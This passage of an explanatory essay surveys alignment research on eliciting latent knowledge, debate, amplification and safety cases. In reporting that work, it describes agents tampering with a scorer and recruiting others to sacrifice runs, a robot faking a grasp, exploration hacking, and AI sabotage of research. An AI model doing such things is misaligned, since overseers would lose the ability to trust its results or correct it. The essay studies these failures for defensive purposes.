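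Canavan and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models. Some used no labels, and others learned from easy questions with correct labels, as in the builder's first proposal for ELK. In one test, each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution mostly shifted accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

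In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The one exception combined many probes, and it didn't do reliably well elsewhere. A third test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no factual answer, and the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. The accompanying blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that one method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

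In a test of spotting malicious computer commands, a probe trained only on an easy task did fairly well on the larger Llama model, scoring 0.87 on the same measure used for the quirky models, but it scored only 0.67 on the smaller one. The team didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, or models that deliberately resist being read.

These experiments show that a method can detect a person's opinion instead of the truth. But the character's opinion was already in the prompt, so the experiments don't show a model working out what a well-informed observer would conclude and reporting that, as the human simulator does.

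### What a confirmed failure story proves

In the builder-breaker game, a failure story counts however unlikely it is, so one that comes true is little evidence of how well Christiano and colleagues forecast. Suppose one researcher thinks carefully and lists 20 possible failures, while another lists everything that isn't impossible and ends up with 2,000, including the same 20. If one of the 20 happens, such as agents tampering with a scorer, both researchers will have predicted it. To find out who forecasts better, you would have to count how many of their other predictions came true. The game's stories come without probabilities or deadlines, so nobody can say which of them were wrong.

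A confirmed story refutes the claim that such a thing couldn't happen. The reasoning behind the scorer story was also right, since training for a high score doesn't favour achieving success over faking it if both score equally well. But that doesn't make the next story on the list likely. The prediction was also very general. A LessWrong moderator who recommended METR's report wrote that people had long expected this broad kind of behaviour, but that the moderator hadn't personally foreseen details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own runs for the group.

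Ordinary experiments had also shown early signs of these failures. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people compare short video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This was a small version of both predictions, four years before the ELK report.

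Researchers also argued on paper that the obvious repairs, such as extra cameras or better-informed labellers, might stop working as models improve. The incidents of 2026 don't test this, because people could still read what the agents had done.

Consistency checks are a better example of theory being useful in advance. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues suspected that a model could always find some way to pass such checks while giving false answers, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. Two years later, Farquhar and colleagues proved something similar for contrast-consistent search. Christiano's team had in mind more demanding checks, which compare answers across many situations, and Canavan and colleagues list more sophisticated consistency checks among the ideas they didn't test. Still, Christiano's team gave researchers a specific, reasoned warning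 about a weakness in a method that didn't exist yet.

The game doesn't determine which of two tied models training will find, so researchers had to run experiments to learn that. Mallen and colleagues' probes usually found the truth, whereas Canavan and colleagues' methods often found political leaning. Canavan and colleagues think the result depends on which feature is more prominent inside the model, which seems hard to have worked out from Bayes nets.

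### Models with alien concepts

The hardest case in the ELK report is a model whose concepts don't match ours. Christiano and colleagues worried less about a model that reasons only about atoms than about a messy mismatch, where some of the model's thinking has no short explanation in human terms.

Nobody has clearly observed such a mismatch, and the quirky models provide some evidence against it, at least for simple questions. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels for Bob's questions, it recovered 98% of the difference between the weak and strong probes. So the model contained the right answer in a simple form even when it gave the wrong one, but the right answer was hard to pick out without those labels.

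But these questions were about things like sums and the locations of cities, where you would expect models trained on text that people wrote to share our concepts. A mismatch seems more likely where AI understands something that people don't, and there researchers have no correct labels to train a probe on.

A probe that fails wouldn't show that a model has alien concepts, either. The model might not contain the answer, the probe might have found the wrong feature, or the answer might be stored in a form that a simple formula can't extract but a better tool could. This makes the story very hard to confirm or rule out by experiment, which is a reason to study it on paper but also not to put much confidence in it.

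### Knowing what to measure

Christiano and colleagues also claimed, more modestly, that even if nobody ever solves ELK in the worst case, understanding where the best methods could fail would show researchers what to measure and watch for.

The quirky models support this. Mallen and colleagues say they are extending the ELK approach, and the key part of their experiment closely follows the report's first counterexample by training where two explanations agree and testing where they differ. They also trained an alarm on the model's internal activity for Alice's easy questions, so that it would flag anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. The work is still influencing experiments. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains an alternate persona inside a model to reveal what the model knows, cites both the ELK report and the quirky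 models.

Researchers can also arrive at such tests without theory. Canavan and colleagues chose features such as flattery and political bias because these were known problems in language models, and they don't cite the ELK report.

Measuring a method's accuracy also requires questions with known answers. Researchers can test a method by hiding the answers from it, as both teams did, but they must then assume that it will work the same way on questions nobody can answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that if people used one of these methods to catch AIs breaking the law in ways no human would notice, they might see no sign that it was inadequate until it failed catastrophically.

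A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails the company uses in its products would have detected the later attack as unsafe, which suggests that OpenAI had a way to detect the attack but wasn't using it on these runs.

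## How worst-case guarantees combine, and what debate and amplification show

Developers rarely use a safety method by itself. They might use one model to screen the plans that another proposes, or use this year's model to help train next year's. If every new combination needs its own tests, much of the safety work has to be redone each time. A worst-case guarantee is supposed to avoid this, just as merge sort works inside a larger program whatever lists it is given. The alignment schemes amplification and debate rely on something like this kind of guarantee.

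### A checker inside a search

Suppose a checker's job is to reject dangerous plans. Its developers test it on a large random sample and find that 0.1% of the plans are dangerous ones that it passes. This is a good result under the average-case standard, because someone who submits similar plans one at a time will be misled about once in a thousand.

Now suppose a planner generates 10,000 plans of the same kind and carries out the one the checker scores highest. On average, 10 will be dangerous plans that the checker passes, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. In *My research methodology*, Christiano points out that a faked future can look much better than any real one, so these dangerous plans may well score highest. If they do, the planner will nearly always choose a dangerous plan, even though the checker is just as accurate on random plans as before.

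Connecting two parts turns the output of one into the input of the other. The developers measured the checker's error rate on random plans, but now only its performance on the highest-scoring plans matters. They could test the planner and checker together, but would have to retest whenever someone improved the planner or added a third part.

Suppose instead that the checker's score for a plan is never more than d away from the plan's true value. Call the plan that the planner chooses c, and the best plan on the list b. Then:

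value(c) ≥ score(c) − d ≥ score(b) − d ≥ value(b) − 2d

The first and last steps use the guarantee, and the middle step holds because the planner chose the plan with the highest score. So the chosen plan is within 2d of the best one. If values run from 0 to 100 and d is 3, the chosen plan is at most 6 points worse than the best, however many plans the planner searches. The derivation doesn't depend on how likely any plan is, so the bound holds wherever the plans come from.

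The guarantee is hard to get because it has to cover plans that nobody has thought of yet. It also weakens as the chain gets longer. The error here grew from d to 2d in one step. If each of ten stages can double the error it receives, an initial error of 1 can grow to 1,024. A long chain therefore needs either tiny errors or stages that don't magnify them.

A commenter on Shlegeris's post about worst-case thinking described a simpler way for combined parts to fail. The commenter had worked at a mortgage company whose software relied on a dozen outside services. Each worked more than 95% of the time, but the software was down very often. If twelve services each fail independently 5% of the time, all twelve work at the same time only 54% of the time.

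Average-case guarantees can cope with this kind of failure if the parts are reliable enough. If twelve services each fail 0.1% of the time, one or more will be down at most 1.2% of the time. But this calculation doesn't help when a planner ends up choosing the cases where a part fails.

### The model case in cryptography

Cryptographers have studied how guarantees combine especially carefully, because a method can be perfectly secure when used once and insecure when used twice. The one-time pad, for example, encrypts a 0 or a 1 by adding a secret random bit, the key, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 2. An eavesdropper who sees the result learns nothing about the message. But if two programs share a key, she can add their encrypted bits in the same way. The key cancels out, and she learns whether the two messages are the same.

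In 2001, Ran Canetti proposed a definition of security, universal composability, that rules out such surprises. It starts from an imaginary trusted party who does the job perfectly, for example by privately passing a message from the sender to the receiver. A protocol is secure if nobody can tell it apart from the trusted party.

"Nobody" here means no environment, which is Canetti's term for an efficient program that chooses everyone's inputs, sees everyone's outputs, and communicates with the attacker throughout. For every attack on the real protocol, there must be a matching attack on the trusted party's version, such that no environment has more than a negligible chance of telling the two apart.

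This makes it possible to combine protocols safely. Suppose the designers of a large system replace the trusted party with the protocol. If the system then behaved noticeably differently, the rest of the system would be an environment that can tell the protocol from the trusted party, which the definition rules out. So the designers can prove that the system is secure with trusted parties in every role, then replace them with real protocols one by one.

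Universal composability, like the checker's guarantee, assumes nothing about the surrounding system. That requirement is sometimes too strong to meet. In the same year, Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two people can't do even the digital equivalent of handing over a sealed envelope in a universally composable way unless they start with trusted help, such as a random string that neither of them chose. Under weaker definitions of security, they can do it without help.

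More basically, nobody has written down exactly what the trusted party would do, so alignment researchers can't prove that replacing that party with a trained model makes no difference.

### Amplification and its induction

Iterated amplification tries to reach a very capable aligned model in many small steps. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version. Amp(M) denotes a person who answers questions with the help of a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), which gives the person a better helper, then repeat the process.

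Suppose a model can summarise a chapter. A person with 20 copies of it can combine their summaries to summarise a book of 20 chapters. Developers then train a new model to do in one go what the person and the 20 copies did together. With 20 copies of the new model, the same person can summarise 20 books. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge directly. In OpenAI's description, people break each slightly larger task into pieces that the previous system can handle, and the combined solutions become the training data for the next system.

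The case for safety is an argument by induction:

1. The person is aligned.
2. If a model is aligned, a person who works with copies of it is aligned too.
3. If the person and her helpers are aligned, a model trained to imitate them is aligned.

If all three are true, every model in the series is aligned, however capable it is. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* states the hope in this form and adds that any parts of the system that aren't learned, such as a search, must also preserve alignment.

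The third step fails under the worst-case standard. As with the direct translator and the human simulator, a good model and a bad one can give the same answers in training. But the induction needs a model that is also aligned on the new and harder questions it will get in the next round.

The 2020 overview adds a safeguard by having Amp(M) also oversee M during training. The overseer should have an advantage, since it is a person with many copies of M. But the induction holds only if the overseer recognises every misaligned model that training might produce, and nobody has shown that it would.

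The second step is doubtful too. A model may be harmless only because it lacks the power to do certain harmful things or hasn't thought of them. A person with a thousand copies of the model may have that power, and together they may think of those things. So the model needs a kind of alignment that lasts as it becomes more capable, which is much harder to define or test for than good behavior at its present level of ability.

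Even accidental mistakes can build up. Suppose the first model gets 1% of questions wrong, and the person asks it ten questions and needs all ten answers to be right. If the mistakes are independent, she will be wrong 9.6% of the time. If the next model copies her perfectly and she again needs ten right answers, she will be wrong 63% of the time. After one more round, she will almost always be wrong.

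Asking three copies of the model each question and taking the majority answer would cut the first figure from 9.6% to 0.3%. But this works only if the copies make different mistakes, and copies of one model are likely to make the same ones.

In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, amplification efficiently learned complex behaviour on algorithmic problems, without any outside reward. This is good evidence that a system can build up ability from easier subproblems. It says little about the third step, because doing well on such problems doesn't show how a model would behave elsewhere. (Even if every step held, a helper might be unable to explain some of what gradient descent had learned, so ELK would remain unsolved.)

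### Debate and the 2018 theorem

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and described it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and each AI is trained to win. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in this game, but they say experiments have to settle whether this is true in a particular setting.

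One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to split her total, so she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob says the second figure is wrong. Alice splits it again, claiming 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob challenges the 5. After a few more rounds, Alice has to claim that a particular number, say 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

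The judge did a few additions and checked one number. Counting the primes up to a trillion this way takes about 40 splits. The method works because a wrong total must have at least one wrong part, so Bob can trace the mistake to a single number. If Alice's total is right and she splits it correctly, Bob has nothing to challenge.

Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Without a debate, a judge who only checks a proposed solution can settle only problems in NP, which is generally believed to be a much smaller class.

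The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this and described their complexity results only as analogies. The first assumption matters a great deal in the prime example, because Bob has to know which half of the range contains the mistake, and to find that out he may have to count the primes himself.

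They also noticed a case where steps that each look correct don't add up to a correct whole. Suppose Alice has to simulate 100 coin tosses and reports 100 heads. The judge can check any single toss and find nothing wrong, because heads is a plausible result. But the chance of getting 100 heads is less than one in 10³⁰. In any simulation that involves chance, a dishonest debater could choose the random events to suit her conclusion.

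Their own experiment was small. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels was right 59.4% of the time. The researchers then let two players take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer. The players found their moves by searching through possible games, so the experiment didn't test whether training would produce honest debaters.

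### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which humans were both the debaters and the judges. Many of the debates were about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several loopholes, and the researchers changed the rules to close them.

One trick in debates was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. Cross-examination addresses this for AI debaters. The system saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

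They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument in which a few steps are wrong, but she doesn't know which ones. She starts with the answer she has to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and supports her answer, then does the same for that claim, and so on. Eventually she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

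Suppose the finished argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the mistake, and a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long argument that is sound.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. They thought a judge could probably learn to spot this particular trick. But as far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated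 argument for every physics question they had been studying, and these arguments were hard to distinguish from honest ones.

The 2018 theorem still holds, since a debater with unlimited computing power would find the mistake. Researchers already knew that this assumption was a weak point. Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, and that the new finding was how often people could create it in ordinary language. The experiment showed that the assumption mattered much more than researchers had hoped, which would have been hard to learn from the proof.

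Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only arguments that are small enough that random checks would find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like these. They expected the same limit to apply to amplification, which also breaks big questions into small ones.

### Writing the whole argument out

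In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the need for an honest debater with unlimited computing power. The honest side in their protocols needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

In the simplest of these protocols, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any mistake by working through the steps one at a time, and if there are no mistakes, he has no wrong step to point to. Alice has to break every claim into steps that a person could judge, so she can't hide a flaw inside a claim that is too hard for Bob to check.

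The researchers also found a way to handle the coin tosses. Alice states the probability of heads, then she and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If Alice picks 0.7 and Bob picks 0.6, the result is 0.3. This counts as heads if the stated probability is 0.5, because 0.3 is below 0.5. As long as one of them picks at random, the result is random and the other can't steer it.

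When human judgements are probabilistic, the theorem also requires that if no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². Any argument with T steps meets this condition if K is around T, but the judge would then have to make more judgements than there are steps. For an argument of 10,000 steps, the protocol saves work only if K is well below 100.

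Even when K is 1, the published protocol can require about 20 million human answers for a single question. The theorem describes how the required work grows, and a practical version would have to use far fewer answers. The proof is unlikely to contain a hidden error, because the researchers checked a slightly different version of it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

The main limitation is that Alice must be able to write the argument out in full. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version that people can judge may be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. If the AI's reasoning takes a million steps and the length of the human version is the square of that, Alice has to write a trillion steps. She could instead expand only the parts that Bob disputes, but that would let her obfuscate again.

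The judge's reading time is a much smaller problem. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to look at. Suppose answering the question takes a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the location of one he says is wrong. The judge reads the location (20 bits), Alice's result for that operation (1 bit) and the two values that went into it (2 bits), for a total of 23 bits. But the theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments.

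### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking arguments into parts, but gives Bob an easier job than finding the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one smaller claim to continue with and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.

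Alice's reward works like a bet. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 70% chance and Alice says this is too low. Leaving aside a factor that sets the stakes for each round, she gains 0.3 if the claim is true and loses 0.7 if it is false. If 70% is right, she makes nothing on average. In the last round, a human settles the bet by judging whether the claim is true. In earlier rounds, it is settled by Bob's own estimates for the next set of smaller claims, so he loses if his estimates are inconsistent and Alice can tell in which direction.

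Now suppose Alice obfuscates by splitting a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. That estimate is right for whichever part Alice picks, so she can't profit by betting against it, even though Bob hasn't found the flaw.

In both halves of the theorem, d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim into parts, and ρ measures how sensitive Alice's argument is to small errors.

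- If Alice answers honestly, knows the answer to every smaller claim and splits her argument in a stable way, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob who can hold her average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by doing more computation.

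With ρ = 2 and d = 5, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. If she answers only 80% of the questions correctly, Bob can limit her to 0.0125 plus the margin. So she does better by being honest if the margin is below about 0.003. From this, the researchers prove that Alice will answer nearly all the questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium in which she chooses her best strategy, given that Bob will respond as well as he can.

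Her argument must meet a condition called stability: if each smaller answer has at most a small chance p of being wrong, the chance that such errors change the main answer is at most ρp. For example, if 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, someone has to overturn 2 of the 8 to remove the majority. If they choose the 2 at random, each of the 8 has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, and the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 1,200 studies and the same proportions.

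By contrast, a proof with 12 steps fails if any one step is wrong, so someone can ruin it by overturning one step at random. Each step then has only a 1/12 chance of being overturned, so ρ is 12. With 1,200 steps, ρ is 1,200. Here ρ plays the same role as the doubling at each stage in the chain of checkers, which is why the payoffs contain a power of ρ.

If Alice can split a true claim only in an unstable way, she loses even though she is right. The researchers accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. Bob can defend himself against a dishonest Alice without stability, so they need it only to make debate useful. For mathematical claims, they suggest debaters could supply proofs for a computer to check.

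The main proof was wrong when the theorem first appeared, because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the chance that one claim is true given the answers to others). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors of the paper, found the error and fixed it by using the overall probability of each claim instead.

Even the corrected theorem has demanding conditions. In the example with ρ = 2 and d = 5, guaranteeing that Alice is right 90% of the time requires her arguments to be stable on about 99.97% of the questions. She must also know the answers to all the smaller claims on about the same share of questions. Bob's extra computation grows quickly with the number of parts in each split, q, because it includes a factor of q × 2^(3q). That factor is 128 for two parts and more than 10 billion for ten.

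Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove only that a suitable Bob exists. Their construction needs the true answers, so nobody could use it in practice. They hope ordinary training will find something similar, but that's an average-case hope about gradient descent, the kind a breaker would reject. They report that language models debating in front of other models have shown some positive signs on standard test questions, and they suggest how to train debaters using their protocol. A fuller safety case for debate would need evidence from such training as well as theorems.

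Theorists took about five years to respond to the problem that the human debates exposed. Their response needed a correction and works for a particular kind of argument. It also falls short of the worst-case standard. The researchers call their results average-case because they don't prove that the judge can tell who is right on every question. They believe this is unavoidable but haven't proved it.

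This matters when debate is part of a larger system. Suppose debate produces a model that answers 99.9% of questions correctly, averaged over the questions its developers expect. If a planner searches 10,000 plans and uses the model to approve them, the model has the same problem as the checker that wrongly passed 0.1%. The theorem combines guarantees inside the debate, from the smallest claims up to the main one, but its own guarantee doesn't cover a search over plans.

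### Doing without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether developers can count on having two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They use a single AI that has to prove its answer to a much weaker verifier. Complexity theorists have known since around 1990 that a single prover can be enough for any problem in PSPACE. But the paper's protocols work on computations that someone has defined in full, and nobody can write out human judgement as a program.

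Chen and colleagues get around this for answers that are robust, meaning that they stay the same if a small share of the human judgements change. Suppose an answer depends on 10,000 judgements and changes only if more than 5% of them are different. To get a false answer accepted, the AI has to misreport more than 500 judgements. If the verifier checks 400 at random, the chance of missing every false one is about one in 800 million. (The full protocol has more to do, because later questions may depend on earlier answers.)

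This guarantee does carry over to a search. The verifier's chance of being fooled comes from its own random choices, and it is small for every question, not just on average. If a planner tries 10,000 plans, the chance that any false answer gets through is still about one in 80,000, even if the planner picks the hardest plans it can find.

The drawback is that the result has to be robust. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that no single-prover method of this kind can work for every computation that relies on an outside source of answers. If the result depends on every one of those answers being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues think people could often add robustness, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority view. They also have a protocol for sources with a particular algebraic structure, but human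 judgement is unlikely to have that structure.

The conditions in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 papers all require that small errors in human judgement stay small when an argument combines them. Barnes and Christiano had already said in 2020 that an argument is easier to trust if it takes many flaws to break it. A long chain of reasoning that fails if any one step is wrong doesn't meet any of these conditions, unless a computer can check the steps or the AI can write them all out for people to judge.

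These theorems also take human judgement as the standard of truth. They can allow for judges who disagree at random or who are wrong about a small share of questions. But if people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, the protocols will pass the mistake on to the final answer, and a planner that searches widely enough may find plans that benefit from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they still hope to solve.

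## How far a guarantee holds as models grow without new tests

If a training method works whatever a model learns, it should also work on larger models that learn different things. Developers could then keep using it without collecting new evidence for each new model. Experiments can't guarantee this, because they only cover existing models.

A guarantee is most valuable when a method can pass every test and then fail. For example, the ELK report's complexity penalty favours whichever reporter is shorter to describe. Suppose the human simulator always takes a billion bits to describe, while the honest reporter, the direct translator, takes a million in the first generation of models and ten times as many in each later one. For three generations the penalty favours the translator and the method passes every test. In the fourth the two reporters tie, and in the fifth the penalty favours the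 simulator. If generations are only months apart, developers have little time to find another method.

Christiano's version of the claim in *My research methodology* is more cautious. He hopes for methods with a good chance of working even if nobody knows what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive, because he has already considered a very wide range of failures. One commenter thought this was the only claimed benefit that really simplified the problem.

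Christiano also finds some encouragement in machine learning, which relies largely on simple algorithms that look good in theory and keep working at larger scales. But people learned which algorithms scale by running them at increasing sizes, and a worst-case guarantee is supposed to make that kind of evidence unnecessary.

### What still needs an experiment

Christiano expects far more applied work than theory, even for a method that nobody could break on paper. Much of it would be engineering, such as debugging code, collecting data and coping with the differences between the tidy training procedure in the argument and the messier ones that developers use. But he also lists facts that the theory can't supply:

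- The cost of the method. A theorem might limit the overhead without showing how large it is in practice. Researchers would have to measure this, and also how it changes with size. An extra cost of 1% that doubles with every generation passes 1,000% after ten.
- What models can do. The method might need models that can easily predict some of what people want. Christiano thinks this is unusually easy to check, because if the models of 2021 could do a task, later ones probably can too.

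An alignment argument holds up much better as models grow if it relies on what models can do. Those abilities usually persist in larger models, whereas a finding that models can't do something may be out of date as soon as somebody trains a better one.

Wei Dai asked Christiano what else he would do before letting an AI trained this way become potentially superintelligent. Christiano said he would want a lot of work done before any use where a failure would be catastrophic. He would prove whatever properties he could, show how the system might fail if a key claim were wrong, and give the model inputs chosen to break it. He would also change the training procedure in ways that seem as bad as possible but still satisfy the alignment argument, then test the resulting models extensively.

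That last test is useful because it checks the argument as well as the model. If the argument is right, even the badly trained models should be aligned, so one egregiously misaligned model would refute it for models of every size. A pass is less informative, since a larger model might still expose a mistake in the argument.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a full argument might look like in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and they include Irving, one of the inventors of debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Most of the evidence theirs relies on doesn't exist yet, and they describe it as the first such sketch based mainly on theory about training rather than on test results.

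In their scenario, an AI slightly more capable than people does AI research for the company that built it. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one to two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger examined is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To prevent this, the developers train it through debate and keep training it while they use it.

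The case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the AI is in use.
4. An AI that makes so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues break these claims into smaller ones and say what evidence each would need.

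| Claim | What has to be true | Proposed evidence | New evidence for a larger model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Efficient debaters that play this well exist | Proof | No |
| 1 | Training has levelled off | Training results and sample answers | Yes |
| 1 | The debaters aren't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | No reliable method yet | Yes |
| 2 | Debate gives nearly the same answers as judging every possible argument | Proof | No |
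| 2 | Small errors don't change those answers | Left blank | If the questions change |
| 2 | Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates | If the questions change |
| 2 | The model that stands in for the judges imitates them faithfully | Tests of whether it could scheme | Yes |
| 3 | Developers retrain the AI often enough | Checks on the retraining | Yes |
| 4 | Sabotage takes many bad actions | Experts' study of possible attacks | Yes |
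| 4 | The AI can't take that many in one run | Calculation from its error rate | Yes, with new numbers |

Only two of the ten rest on proofs. The proofs would show that good players exist and that debate between them reproduces the answers of a much longer process, but not that gradient descent will find such players. The researchers cite a theorem about how quickly a computer can find the equilibrium of some simpler games, where every strategy can be listed in a table. They call this weak evidence because debate isn't such a game.

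The biggest gap is in the third row. A debater might avoid trying a good counterargument in order to keep it hidden from people, so training never rewards it. This is called exploration hacking, and nobody has a reliable way to rule it out. One idea is to freeze one debater and train its opponent harder. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back, though the opponent might have been holding back too. Developers would have to repeat this kind of test for every new model.

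The case also assumes that the AI isn't capable enough to manipulate how training changes its own weights, and that the stand-in for the judges can't scheme. A larger model might be able to do both. Buhl and colleagues say it is an open question whether tests could still rule out scheming in a sufficiently capable judge.

The fourth claim shows how a more capable model can make the case fail while the theorems stay true. Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions in a run and gets 0.1% of them wrong, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The AI makes ten errors on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of at least 50 is far below one in a trillion. If a more capable model has the same error rate but needs only ten bad actions, the chance of sabotage rises to about 54%. Buhl and colleagues anticipate this problem, and note that even the training during use could teach the AI to do more harm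 in fewer steps.

Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic. An AI that makes 50 errors in one run out of every five and none in the other four has an error rate of 0.1% too. The researchers add another safeguard, which is to debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. This helps much less if the debates tend to miss the same errors.

They say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. It also works only if serious harm requires many bad actions, and they don't expect that to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those systems, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining an AI after a catastrophic mistake would come too late.

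One hope is that early systems could do alignment research under these conditions and help make later ones safe. A comment under *My research methodology* argues that such a helper must be capable enough to be useful but weak enough that people can tell whether it is dangerous, and that perhaps no model is both. The commenter compares this to evolution, where the first mammal was weak enough but not useful enough, humans may be useful enough but are too capable, and apparently nothing in between met both requirements.

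*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to a system's whole life. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use a safety case to keep managing hazards, not just to justify a finished product. Buhl and colleagues plan for constant retraining, but the table suggests that a developer would have to redo most of their case for each new model.

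### Security proofs and the attacks they missed

Cryptographers have long experience of proofs that real systems outgrow. In his exchange with Wei Dai about cryptography, Christiano suggested a test. Take SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to distant computers, and compare a published security proof with modern software. He listed four possibilities:

- The proof has no important weakness.
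- People already know of one.
- An interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.
- An expert could find one with a lot of effort.

Christiano guessed that either people already knew of a weakness or nobody had cared enough to look, in which case a layperson could find one. After skimming the proof, he thought its authors probably knew of attacks it didn't cover. He also asked whether Dai believed anyone had expected these proofs to rule out every attack.

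The history of SSH only partly supports him. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues (2016), in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, recount that other researchers proved a variant of SSH's core secure in 2002. An SSH packet begins with its encrypted length. The receiver decrypts the length, waits for that many bytes, and then checks whether anyone has tampered with the packet. The proof treated each packet as if it arrived all at once.

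In 2009, Albrecht and others published an attack that sends the packet in pieces. The attacker copies an encrypted block from someone's message and sends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts the block and reads the first part as a length. The attacker then sends a few more bytes at a time until the receiver reports an error. The number of bytes sent reveals that length, which is part of the secret message.

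Until then, no model of this kind of encryption had accounted for messages sent in pieces. Theorists added this to their models and proved other versions of SSH secure. The developers of OpenSSH, a leading SSH program, patched the old version, but Albrecht and colleagues found that an attacker could get around the patch by measuring time instead of counting bytes. When they scanned the internet in late 2015, about 131,000 OpenSSH servers were still vulnerable to the original attack and another 20,000 to the new one.

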